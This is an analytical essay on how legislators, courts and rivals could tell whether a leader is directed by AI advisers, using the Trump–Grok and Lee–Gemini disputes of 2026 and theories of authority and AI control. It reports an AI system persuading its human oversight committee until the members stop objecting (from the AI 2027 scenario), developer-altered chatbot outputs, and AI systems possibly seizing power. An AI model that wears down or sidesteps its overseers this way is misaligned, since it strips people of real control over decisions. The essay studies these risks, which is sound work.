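# How to verify that a human leader is not under the direction of AI systems

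## The question and two cases from October 2026

Verifying that a human leader is not under the direction of AI systems means establishing, from evidence other than the leader's own word, that the person who holds an office also makes its decisions. Regents, courtiers and chiefs of staff have sometimes governed in another person's name, and parliaments and courts have had to work out when that was happening. AI systems change the problem because one commercial product can advise a president, the ministry that briefs him and the opposition at the same time, and the company that runs it can change its answers without telling any of them.

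Leaders can take advice, including bad advice, and still be leaders. Outsiders want to rule out subordination, where AI systems regularly determine what the leader decides and the leader has no practical ability to decide otherwise. In October 2026, opponents of two presidents, one American and one South Korean, publicly accused them of something close to this.

### Trump, Grok and the capture of Maduro

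On 1 October 2026 TIME magazine published *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a long profile of the US president, Donald Trump. It reported that Elon Musk had come to the Oval Office in December 2025 for a secret meeting, during which Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprinted the passage about Venezuela. US forces were then striking Venezuelan boats that Trump accused of smuggling drugs, and he asked Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to one official who was present, Grok replied that Maduro was widely disliked and repressive, and that many Venezuelans would be glad to see him fall. Trump ordered the capture the following month, and crowds did celebrate. Officials recalled that he came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

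Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump on 28 October to ask whether he had been taking Grok's advice on official business (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026). They told him to preserve every prompt (the text a user types in) that he or his staff had submitted to a chatbot for official duties, and every output. They based their argument on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes the papers of a presidency public property. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) notes that they also asked for a briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November.

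The letter complains that Trump consulted a "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone" technology and did not consult Congress, which holds the power to declare war. It also complains that he and his advisers exposed secrets by using unsecured commercial products, and that they opened US policy to the influence of the chatbot's designer, in this case Musk, who has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro's government. A leak of secrets is serious, but it doesn't affect who makes the decision. The designer's influence could, and Musk's presence in the room makes that influence harder to trace. If Grok's replies had swayed Trump, an investigator would still have to ask whether the influence came from the machine or its owner.

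The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* quotes the White House's one-sentence answer, taken from Politico: "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." The word "required" leaves open whether the White House counts chatbot sessions among the records it must keep, and IBTimes UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* (2026) gives reason to wonder. It relays a report that the Justice Department issued an opinion in April calling the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, which is being challenged in federal court. It adds that no court has ruled on whether the act covers chatbot logs, that a minority party cannot compel a briefing, and that the law allows some preserved records to stay closed to the public.

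It is unclear whether the White House gave the briefing by 11 November. In the midterm elections of 3 November, the Republicans lost both the House and the Senate, which according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) will give Democrats new powers over budgets, hearings and subpoenas. Raskin and Garcia are in line to chair their committees when the new Congress sits in January 2027. They will then be able to demand by subpoena what they could only request in October, though a president can fight a subpoena in court.

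No public evidence shows that Grok determined the operation, a point that The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* made in its account of the letter. The public record consists of a question, a reply, and a raid some weeks later, and the reply comes from the memory of a single unnamed official. To tell advice from direction, an outsider would need to know a good deal more:

- **How far the plan had gone before the meeting.** Trump's question took the capture as a possibility and asked about its reception, which suggests that the idea did not come from Grok. Dated planning papers, or testimony from military staff, could show whether he already leaned towards the raid. If he did, the reply at most reassured him.
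- **The whole exchange.** One remembered answer does not reveal whether Trump asked for objections, whether other replies carried warnings, or whether Musk suggested the wording.
- **What his human advisers told him.** If diplomats and intelligence analysts had given the same forecast, Grok's reply added little. If they had given the opposite forecast and Trump preferred Grok's for no reason he could state, that would count towards direction.
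- **What he would have done had the reply been discouraging.** No log can contain this. The nearest substitute is his conduct over many decisions: whether he ever rejects what a chatbot recommends, and on what grounds.

The lawmakers' questions cover only part of this. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they asked about record-keeping, vendor contracts, limits on classified information, the logging and auditing of staff use, outside access to prompts, and past incidents. They also asked for a description of Trump's personal use of chatbots, including any use in the company of outsiders such as Musk. Congress would learn from full answers what Trump asked and what the chatbots replied, but very little about what he thought beforehand, so the answers would barely address the last item on the list above.

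The admiration officials reported may matter more than the December reply. A leader who credits a system with foresight after one correct forecast has a motive to check it less carefully next time.

### Lee, Gemini and the Cabinet table

In South Korea, the president published the exchange himself. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* traces the dispute to a Tuesday Cabinet meeting in October, which the head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended, as President Lee Jae Myung wished. Heads of investigative bodies had customarily stayed away from Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that the agency might have to investigate the president, his party or his officials, and that attending Cabinet meetings would compromise it.

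Lee replied on X the next day with answers from Google's chatbot, under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to the answers, the demand that the heads of the agency and the Prosecution Service stay out of Cabinet contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority.

His opponents then put their own questions to Gemini. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party, the main opposition, received a warning that attendance could create a perception of compromised independence. Yoon Sang-hyun, of the same party, told a parliamentary audit that Gemini's answer described regular attendance as inappropriate. Their colleague Na Kyung-won received a similar warning and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader asked whether Lee's suspended criminal trials should resume, and Gemini answered that of course they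 should. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, suggested replacing the president with Gemini.

The answers conflict less than the politicians suggested. Lee asked what the statute permits, his critics asked how the practice would look, and each side treated its own answer as settling the whole dispute. A president can have the legal power to summon an agency chief to Cabinet and still damage public trust in the agency by using it.

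Lee's office denied that he was relying on a chatbot to govern. His senior secretary for public relations, Sung Ki-hong, told reporters that the president "only checked facts on laws with the AI". Lee said he had already known the answer and had cited Gemini to show that the criticism defied basic logic.

Outsiders can judge this case better than the American one. Their most useful evidence is that Lee had been calling for the agency chiefs to attend since January, about nine months before he posted Gemini's answers. Unless he also consulted Gemini before January, it cannot have given him the policy. He seems to have already had a position and wanted a neutral-sounding authority to quote in support. That reading still depends partly on his own account, and the public saw only the answers he chose to post. A verifier would want the wording of his questions, any replies he discarded, and the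 advice of his government's lawyers. A legal memorandum from before January that reached the same conclusion would be strong evidence that Gemini was not directing him. Evidence that he adopted the legal argument only after Gemini supplied it, and then held to it against his own lawyers' advice, would suggest that it was.

The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* compared the two presidents. Trump confirmed to reporters aboard Air Force One that he personally uses AI, but when they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Lee was ridiculed for his candour, which gives other leaders a reason to keep quiet.

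### Leader, adviser system and verifier

Both disputes involve the same three roles. The leader is the human with the formal right to make the decision in question, such as a president, a minister, a field commander or a chief executive.

An adviser system is any AI system whose outputs inform, recommend, draft or filter what reaches the leader. The definition is deliberately wide because the chatbot a president uses directly may matter less than the other systems. Grok was one of at least two AI systems connected with the Venezuelan raid. Lidovky.cz's Czech-language report *Trump konzultoval únos Madura s Muskovým chatbotem Grok. Je důvtipný, chválil ho* relays the Wall Street Journal's finding that the Pentagon had used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in the operation. The letter from Raskin and Garcia describes a case, which CNN had reported in September, where a leader who had never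 used a chatbot could have ordered a military interception because of a chatbot's error. US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because an intelligence report alleged that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then discovered that the report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

The verifier is the party that wants to check whether the leader is in control rather than take the leader's word for it. Verifiers differ greatly in what they can see.

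| Verifier | What it can reach | Where its access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative minority | Letters, public questions, leaks | It cannot compel an answer |
| Legislative majority | Hearings, subpoenas, control of budgets | The leader can resist in court, and delay may outlast the question |
| Court | Documents and sworn testimony | It needs a case before it, and usually acts after the event |
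| Press and public | Interviews, leaks, whatever the leader posts | They see what someone chose to reveal |
| Rival state | Public conduct, diplomacy, intelligence | The leader's government guards its deliberations from rivals above all |
| Official or soldier under orders | The order, its channel, sometimes the meeting | There may be little time to ask, and a penalty for asking |
| AI system that takes orders | The text and credentials that arrive with an instruction | It has no view of the room the instruction came from |

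Few of these parties are neutral. Raskin and Garcia wrote six days before an election, and Lee's critics had opposed his Cabinet practice before anyone mentioned Gemini. It is easy to accuse a leader of taking direction from a chatbot and hard to refute the accusation, so a verification method is worth having only if it can show when the accusation is false as well as when it is true.

### What a language model does when a leader asks for advice

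Grok, Gemini and Claude all run on large language models, which are programs that take in text and calculate which words are likely to come next. The model adds a word or part of a word, takes in the lengthened text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. When a president types a question, the model usually also receives standing instructions from the company, the earlier conversation, and sometimes the results of a web search.

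The reply therefore depends heavily on the wording of the question, as the Korean politicians found. It also depends on chance, because the program usually picks among several likely words. The Korea Times cites two researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who noted that chatbots can answer identical questions differently. An investigator who typed Trump's question into Grok today might not get the reply Trump read in December 2025, especially if the company has changed the model since. To establish what Trump read, the investigator would need a record of the session.

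The developer can also shift the answers for every user at once. In their letter, the House Judiciary Committee Democrats recall that Musk had Grok adjusted to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, and that in July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler. They also quote Grok's own explanation, that "Elon's recent tweaks" were to blame. This quotation is weaker evidence than the lawmakers suggest. When asked why it produced a statement, a model generates a plausible explanation the same way it generates any other text, and that explanation may not match what the engineers did. A verifier therefore cannot find out how an adviser system works, or whom it serves, by asking it.

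Even a program with no aims of its own could determine what a government does if the leader always adopted its output.

### The right to decide and the act of deciding

Much of the argument in both countries is about formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and so misses the question of control. Raskin and Garcia say that Trump had no right to attack Venezuela without Congress. In his post, Lee defends his legal power over two agencies. Settling whether either president had the legal right to act would not show whether the judgement was his own or a machine's.

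A common safeguard in the use of AI is to keep a human in the loop, so that no action proceeds until a human approves it. The Venezuelan raid met that condition at the top, since Trump ordered it. But a person can approve an action without having had time to consider refusing. Lidovky.cz reports a claim by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's head of AI, that Grok enabled US forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the war with Iran. The Trump administration used that statement in court to defend an xAI data centre, so it may overstate what Grok did. If the figures are right, US forces fired at a new target about every three minutes, too fast for any one person to have studied each one.

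Even when people have time to check a machine's output, they may not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Chinese ship may be an example, although the letter does not say whether the report's author had contrary evidence. Other officials caught the mistake before anyone boarded the ship, which shows that the bias can be avoided.

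### Who needs the answer

A historian can work out later whether Trump or Grok judged the mood in Caracas, but people who have to act on what a leader says need to know before they act.

Suppose a president promises a rival that he will not strike first. The rival has some reason to trust the promise because the president himself will decide whether to keep it, and he will remember making it and know the consequences of breaking it. If the AI systems that advise him in effect make that decision, the promise will last only as long as their outputs favour keeping it. A software update could then reverse the policy even though the president had not changed his mind.

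Orders raise a similar difficulty. A soldier or civil servant obeys a lawful order partly because the person who gave it is accountable to voters and courts. An AI system built to obey a particular office-holder also relies on that accountability, and it has to distinguish his own instructions from those of another AI system that he is passing on. If nobody in the chain of command exercised judgement, the person accountable for the order can explain only that he followed a recommendation.

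One reply is that dependence on a good AI adviser might make a leader more reliable. A president who relied on a consistent system could keep promises that a moody president would break, and a rival might well prefer that. But the rival would then need to know which system was advising the president, who could alter it, and whether the president could overrule it on impulse.

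## When following advice becomes subordination

A leader is subordinate to AI systems when the systems advising him regularly determine his decisions and he has no practical ability to decide otherwise on grounds they did not supply. Records of many decisions can show whether the first condition holds, but they are poor evidence of whether he could decide otherwise if he had cause to, which is the central question in most hard cases.

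Practical ability requires more than the right to refuse. A president can decline to sign anything, but if he has ten minutes, no staff who have studied the question and no knowledge of his own, his refusal would be a guess. A sensible person doesn't overturn a reasoned recommendation on a guess. The condition about grounds covers a subtler case, in which a leader reads a system's argument for each of two options and picks one. If the system had written the arguments differently, he might have chosen the other option and never known why. To be independent, he needs some reasons from elsewhere, such as his own experience, a colleague who disagrees, or a conviction about what his country should never do.

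Several ordinary conditions resemble subordination, and the most common is taking advice. A leader who takes advice weighs each recommendation against what else he knows and wants. He may still follow nearly all of them, because good advisers are usually right. Courts and statutes draw their own lines between advising a decision-maker and directing one, but in ordinary use the difference is whether the decision-maker weighs the recommendation before acting on it.

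A leader can depend more on a tool than on an adviser and still give up less control. A finance minister can't check the arithmetic of a national budget by hand, so she accepts whatever total the software produces, but she still decides what to spend. A system that ranks spending plans from best to worst is not a tool in this sense, because somebody had to decide what counts as better, and she may not know who.

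When a leader delegates a decision to an AI system, the system makes the choice. A health minister might let a system assign hospital beds, read the results each month, and keep enough trained staff to take the work back. The system makes thousands of assignments that the minister never sees, but he chose to delegate them and can reverse that decision. If the hospitals dismiss the staff who used to do the work, he becomes less able to take it back, even though no rule has changed.

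A single deception can deprive a leader of all control over one decision. Whoever ordered US forces to prepare to intercept the Chinese ship was acting on a chatbot's mistake, but could distrust the next report. The word "regularly" excludes such cases from the definition. A leader would meet the definition if the same system misled him month after month and he had no other source to expose it, whether or not anyone meant to mislead him.

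### A doctor, a chess engine and a leader who always agrees

When a president's doctor tells him to change his heart medicine, he can't judge the pharmacology and doesn't try. This is deference, which means adopting a recommendation because of its source, without judging its merits. Few people would say that the doctor governs the president, because the doctor has authority only over his health, another doctor can examine him, and he can tell whether he feels better. Without those limits, a doctor who chose all the other doctors and decided on health grounds which ministers the president was strong enough to see would be well on the way to running the government.

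The best chess engines play far above the human level. A president who plays chess by post and copies every move from an engine contributes nothing to the moves. He could play a different move, but he would have no chess reason to. He may have another reason, such as wanting to lose to his granddaughter, and he remains free to act on it. He also decides whether to play and against whom. This division of decisions works because everyone knows the aim of chess in advance. Government has no agreed measure of success, so a system that recommends a policy is also applying some standard, which the leader may never have chosen.

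The hardest case is a leader who accepts every recommendation but could stop tomorrow. Suppose two prime ministers have each accepted all 400 recommendations they received. The first reads the system's reasoning, keeps economists and diplomats who brief her separately, and has found no reason to disagree. The second let her staff go two years ago. If both had to stop using the system, the first would work more slowly for a while, but the second would not know how to govern. Only the second is subordinate, although their decisions look identical from outside.

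The first prime minister's ability to disagree matters even though she never uses it, because she would have disagreed had her diplomats' briefing pointed the other way. Someone can investigate this by finding out whether the separate briefings exist and whether she reads them. If she leaves them unread for long enough, she will end up in the same position as the second prime minister, and no document will record when that happened.

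### Aghion and Tirole's model of who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole observed that a country's president likewise has real control over few of the executive branch's decisions. They attributed this to differences in information. A superior who can reverse any decision will refrain from doing so if her subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

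Their model has two players, a principal who holds the right to decide and an agent who makes proposals. They face at least three possible projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. For each player at least one of the projects would turn out very badly, so a player who knows nothing would rather do nothing than choose blindly. The principal can study the question, at a cost in time and effort, and she becomes fully informed with probability E. The agent studies it too and becomes informed with probability e. There are then three possible outcomes:

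- With probability E, the principal is informed and picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposed.
- With probability (1 − E)e, she is uninformed and he is informed. She approves his proposal, because anything she picked herself would probably be worse.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither of them knows anything and nothing happens.

In this example, the principal is a busy leader and the agent is an AI system. If the leader masters one question in ten (E = 0.1) and the system has a well-founded proposal on 95 in a hundred (e = 0.95), the system's choice prevails 85.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95), even though the leader signs every decision and has the right to reverse any of them. The leader's own choice prevails 10% of the time, and nobody acts in the remaining 4.5%.

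How much this harms her depends on how far the two sides' interests coincide, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence and write as α. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the agent's favourite project is also the principal's. If α = 0.9, the leader approves a project she wouldn't have chosen with full information in 8.55% of cases (0.855 × 0.1). If α = 0.5, the figure is 42.75%. She rubber-stamps in both situations, so nobody can tell from her approvals which one she is in.

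The model also shows why a sensible leader lets this happen. If her favourite project is worth B to her, she can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB before subtracting the effort of studying. The first term comes from decisions she makes herself and the second from those she leaves to the agent. Studying harder therefore gains her (1 − αe)B per unit of E, and she stops when the extra effort outweighs that gain. The gain falls as the agent improves. With α = 0.9, it is 0.55B when the agent is informed half the time, but 0.145B, about a quarter as much, when the agent is informed 95% of the time. Rational leaders will therefore check AI systems less as those systems get better at their work.

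Counting a leader's refusals is a poor way to tell who is deciding. In the model, the leader overrules a proposal only when she is informed about it and her interests differ from the agent's. She therefore overrules a share E(1 − α) of proposals, where E is the chance that she is informed and α is the chance that their interests agree. A leader who is informed about 10% of proposals and shares her adviser's interests 90% of the time overrules 1% of them. So does a leader who is informed about 50% and shares her adviser's interests 98% of the time, and an observer who saw only the refusals could not tell the two apart. Aghion and Tirole list refusals among the possible measures of real authority, but they warn that agents may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. They also suggest asking who benefits from the decisions and whose favour people in the organisation seek. For example,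 if AI systems had come to run a ministry, officials might start writing their memos to suit the software.

Overload and deadlines both shift real authority to the agent. A principal who supervises many agents has less attention for each, so she investigates each one's proposals less. Aghion and Tirole also model a case where she can investigate only after the proposal arrives, and delay reduces her profit. The sooner the opportunity expires, the less she investigates, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without investigating. Heads of government routinely have too many decisions and too little time.

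Some unexamined approvals are harmless. A superior may build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, and let a minor decision stand even though she knows of a better one. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, since she has the information and chooses not to use it. They also analyse delegation that the principal can reverse at a cost. She reverses a decision only when she stands to gain more than the reversal costs, and their example from politics is impeachment. The same calculation applies to the minister with the hospital beds. If rebuilding the old staff would take a year and a great deal of money, he will take the work back only to avoid a disaster and will tolerate lesser problems.

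### Where the model's assumptions fail for AI

Aghion and Tirole assume that α is greater than zero, meaning that the agent's favourite project does the principal some good on average. An uninformed principal therefore prefers his proposal to nothing. In a footnote, they consider the case where one of the projects would leave her worse off than doing nothing. She can then withhold approval until the agent has shown that he isn't proposing the harmful one. This works if the information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it immediately when shown it. If she can't, the information is "soft" and the proposal amounts to a suggestion. Grok's forecast about Maduro's capture was soft in this sense, because Trump had no way to check it in the room.

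The principal in the model also knows what α is. Real leaders judge their human advisers from long acquaintance and from what each stands to lose if things go wrong. They have much less to go on with an AI system, which an update can change overnight. Congruence might also be high on flood defences and negative on the regulation of AI companies. A leader who believes that α is 0.9 when it is below zero will behave as the model predicts for 0.9, and will approve proposals that leave her worse off than doing nothing.

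The model also treats the work of different subordinates as independent. A government that uses one company's system for defence, trade and health loses the protection this independence provides. The same flaw can affect all three areas, so a second opinion from another copy of the system adds little.

The usual case for leaving subordinates unsupervised is weaker when the subordinate is an AI system. In the model, closely supervised agents expect to be overruled, so they make less effort to find good projects. That gives managers a good reason to leave people alone. A chatbot doesn't work less hard because the user rejected its last ten answers, so a leader who checks it closely loses little besides her own time.

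### Raz and Pettit on a leader with an excellent adviser

If an AI system is informed 95% of the time and the leader it advises 10%, she may be right to follow it. Joseph Raz's *The Problem of Authority* (2006) asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to another's. Raz's answer, which he called the service conception, treats authority as a service to the person who obeys. Roughly, a person has good reason to follow someone's directives if doing so helps him act on the reasons he already has better than he would alone. A patient who wants to live, but would pick the wrong drug on her own, serves her own purpose by obeying the doctor. Raz adds that acting correctly must matter more in the case at hand than deciding for oneself. For example, someone might reasonably prefer to choose her own husband even if an expert would choose better.

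By this reasoning, a president who wants to avoid war serves his own goal by following the advice of an AI system that predicts wars better than his generals do. If he ignored it to prove his independence, other people would suffer because of his vanity.

The argument needs evidence that the leader does better by deferring, and in some fields nobody can collect it. A government can compare ten years of flood forecasts with ten years of floods, but it can't do the same for the capture of foreign presidents. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also argues that sound outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions have authority. If Rondel is right, a president who defers to a wise system may govern well and still wrong the voters, who chose him to use his own judgment.

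Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, starts from the power one party holds over another. In his *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, freedom means not being subject to someone else's will, even a benevolent one. Isaiah Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if he never shuts one, everyone who walks through depends on his goodwill. Roman writers made the same point about slaves with kind masters. Pettit had been developing this view since at least *Freedom as Antipower* (1996).

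In Pettit's account, a doorkeeper can interfere by misrepresenting an option as well as by removing it, and an adviser who writes the leader's briefings can misrepresent options every day. The doorkeeper must also be an agent, meaning a person or a corporate body. Natural obstacles limit what people can do, but they don't dominate anyone. It is debatable whether an AI system is an agent in this sense, but the company that runs it plainly is. Raskin and Garcia complained that Musk had used his power to change Grok's answers, but by Pettit's standard that power would be a problem even if Musk had never used it.

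Pettit makes an exception for hindrances that are subject to the person's own will. This exception would cover an adviser system that a government ran on its own machines and could inspect and alter, but it does not cover a company's model that a government rents access to.

A leader might use an AI system that is right more often than her cabinet and comes from an honest company. On Raz's view, she has good reason to follow it in the areas where its record is good. On Pettit's view, she is not free, because even an honest company dominates her if it can alter the system whenever it chooses. Both can be right, because deference can be justified even when the person deferring is not free. But while the results stay good, Raz's view gives her no reason to change anything, whereas Pettit's gives her a reason to take away the company's power to alter the system, perhaps even if that leaves her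 with a slightly worse one.

Domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If it didn't, Pettit's standard would condemn nearly every government in history, because every head of government depends on people who could deceive him. Pettit says the degree depends partly on whether the power to interfere is lasting or a matter of momentary luck, and on how much difficulty or danger the interfering party would face. An intelligence chief who lies to a president risks prison, and other agencies may catch him. A company that shifts how its model describes a foreign government may break no law, and few users would notice, so there is good reason to worry more about the company.

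Pettit's question is also easier for a verifier to investigate. A verifier can use contracts, access permissions and update logs to establish who is able to change a system, even if nobody ever has. To show that deference serves a leader well, the verifier would have to track outcomes for years.

Domination and subordination can occur separately. A leader with her own staff and firm convictions may use a chatbot that its maker could distort. This exposes her to the maker's power but doesn't make her subordinate. Another leader might follow an old program that she doesn't understand and nobody can alter. She would be subordinate even though no person or company dominated her.

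### Control over a system and independence of it

A government can give a good answer about whether people control its AI systems and still hide whether the output of those systems determines what a particular person decides. Most writing about humans and AI covers only the first question.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Campaigners and diplomats wanted humans to remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and morally responsible for them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) examines what such control requires and argues that a human in the loop isn't enough. That person may lack the information or the options to influence anything, like someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

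In their work on free will, the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone in the grip of a phobia fails the first test, because he can see an excellent reason to leave the house and still not go. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account on this work, turning the tests into two conditions for systems that include machines.

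The first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. Good results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

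The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others can justly hold him to account for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition.

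Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons, but these can come from designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the person using it. This is sensible for a self-driving car, since society wants the car to obey traffic law more than a driver's whims. But a system that advises a president could be under excellent control by its developer while the president who follows it controls nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that a manipulated person responds to someone else's reasons rather than his own. A subordinate leader may be in that position even though the system directing him meets the tracking condition.

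Control over the system and the leader's independence can combine in any of four ways:

| | Leader has his own grounds for deciding | Leader has none |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans control the system** | A minister uses a model that her department maintains, and overrules it when her diplomats know better | A president adopts whatever a company's well-run chatbot recommends |
| **Nobody controls the system** | A general reads recommendations that no engineer can explain, and makes his own plan | A cabinet approves recommendations that no engineer can explain |

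Inspectors who examine only the system would pass everyone in the first row, including the president.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with the example of a thermometer, which responds to temperature but not humidity. Someone who changes jobs only for a higher salary is tracking money, even if he says he wants fulfilment. Likewise, a president's decisions are tracking the software if they shift when a developer releases a new version of its model and nothing else has changed. If the model's recommendations stay the same but his decisions shift after he loses a by-election, they are tracking something of his own. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also argue that a person's responsibility should match his ability and authority to control the system. By that standard, a leader who answers to parliament for decisions he had no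 real ability to change has too much responsibility.

The timing of a leader's involvement also matters. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures before or during an operation, and use "oversight" for review afterwards and for setting policy. A president who approves each air strike appears to have control, while one who studies last month's strikes and rewrites the rules has oversight. If the first president approves a result that software has already determined, his part is what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer" of human oversight, and the second president may have more influence over the war.

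Manheim and Homewood also give the example of a factory in which an inspector checks what an automated line produces. Managers can describe the inspector as a separate check on the line or as one component of a larger system, and the work is the same either way. Similarly, a government that says its president supervises an AI system has chosen one possible description of his role, and an outsider still has to find out what he does each day.

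A more recent paper changes what the word "control" refers to. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reviewed the literature on "loss of control" and found that most of it concerns AI systems that humans fail to constrain, often with no definition of control at all. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook, they point out, will still be hungry. To be in control, a person or group needs:

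- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall one.

Measured this way, a president who can't get a budget through parliament has lost some control, though he is nobody's subordinate. The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose an AI adviser proposes a country's goals and then achieves them. The president approves each plan, the plans succeed and the economy grows. He lacks the first item on the list, and he may never notice because nothing has gone wrong.

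Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another, as the president does with his chess engine. They also cite a division of human disempowerment into three kinds: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's ability to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, where they play the main part in deciding the future. A successful but subordinate president is a case of disenfranchisement within a single office, and he may be the least likely person to complain because he gets good results.

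### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

The accounts so far distinguish who chooses from who has power. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft published for comment, draws a similar distinction for AI systems far more capable than today's. A decision handoff happens when people let AI systems make decisions, either openly or by having a human approve whatever the systems recommend. A trust handoff happens when people put AI systems in a position to do great harm if they turned against their users, and rely on them not to.

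Either can happen without the other. A government might let AI systems run the security of its own networks while its ministers go on making policy, which hands over trust but few decisions. In principle, a government could also hand over decisions without trust if its safeguards were good enough to stop the systems from seizing power if they tried, though Kokotajlo finds this hard to imagine. Trust handoff resembles Pettit's doorkeeper in that both involve a power that may go unused.

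Trusting an AI system is not enough reason to hand decisions over to it. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. One candidate might lie to the board and scheme against its members. Another would never do that and would obey every instruction, but has different values and a greater appetite for risk. The board could be wise to reject the second candidate even if it trusted him completely.

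He compares a decision handoff to the relationship between a child king and his Grand Vizier. The king can overrule the vizier whenever he likes, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Kokotajlo finds the same relationship in AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which an American AI system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart and a human oversight committee approves it. The committee used to object to the system's proposals. Each time, the system patiently explained why the objection was mistaken and persuaded the members, and eventually they stopped objecting.

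The committee meets the definition of subordination, even though nobody ever overruled it. Its members had the right to refuse, but whenever they tried, arguments from the system they were supposed to be judging changed their minds. They might have been wrong to refuse every time, but they couldn't tell whether they were wrong or had just been out-argued.

The prime minister who keeps separate advisers and has accepted all 400 of the system's recommendations is a different case. An outsider could have predicted all her decisions by studying the system, so by the vizier test she has handed them over. But she isn't subordinate, because she could still decide differently if her advisers gave her reason to. A rival forecasting her next move can study the system and ignore her, but one counting on her to refuse a disastrous recommendation needs to know about her advisers.

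One reader of the draft objected that both concepts were slippery and close to unfalsifiable. The reader argued that the employees of any company could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody says the shareholders have "handed off trust" to them, and that without a fixed threshold no one can show whether a handoff has happened. The reader preferred to ask how much oversight exists, how well designed the checks are, and whether power sits with one AI system or with several that compete. Kokotajlo replied that the concepts weren't unfalsifiable, but that he would like them to be easier to measure and that the comparison with employees had left him dissatisfied with his own terms. The objection applies especially to trust handoff, because unused power leaves little evidence of its size.

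Another reader proposed a category called "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes all his own decisions but bases them on an AI system's briefings. The reader thought this might actually be a decision handoff. Under the definition of subordination, it is one if the briefings are his only source of reasons, however long he deliberates and however freely he seems to choose.

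## What titles, signatures and launch codes prove

A president who takes all his reasons from an AI system's briefings still holds his office, signs his orders and carries his launch codes. Outsiders often see little beyond these formal markers of authority. Most of these markers exist to expose forgers, impostors and usurpers. A leader under the direction of an AI system is none of these, so he can pass every check meant to catch them.

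### Office and title

An office shows who has the right to decide and who must answer for the result, but not whether the holder uses that right. Two cases from September 2025 show that someone can have a title without control, or control without the title.

In Japan, Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researches AI, won the contest to head Path to Rebirth, a small party with no seats in parliament. He announced that an AI system would lead the party, with him as its assistant. The system would decide matters such as how to share out the party's resources, but would not dictate its members' political activities. Okumura was still the party's human head, so he presumably kept the powers its rules give a leader, including the power to drop the system. His announcement is evidence that he meant to defer to the system, but it also brought the defeated party a lot of publicity. To check whether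 he did defer, a verifier would want to know what happened the first time he disagreed with the system about money.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. Diella had started that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the legal power stayed with him.

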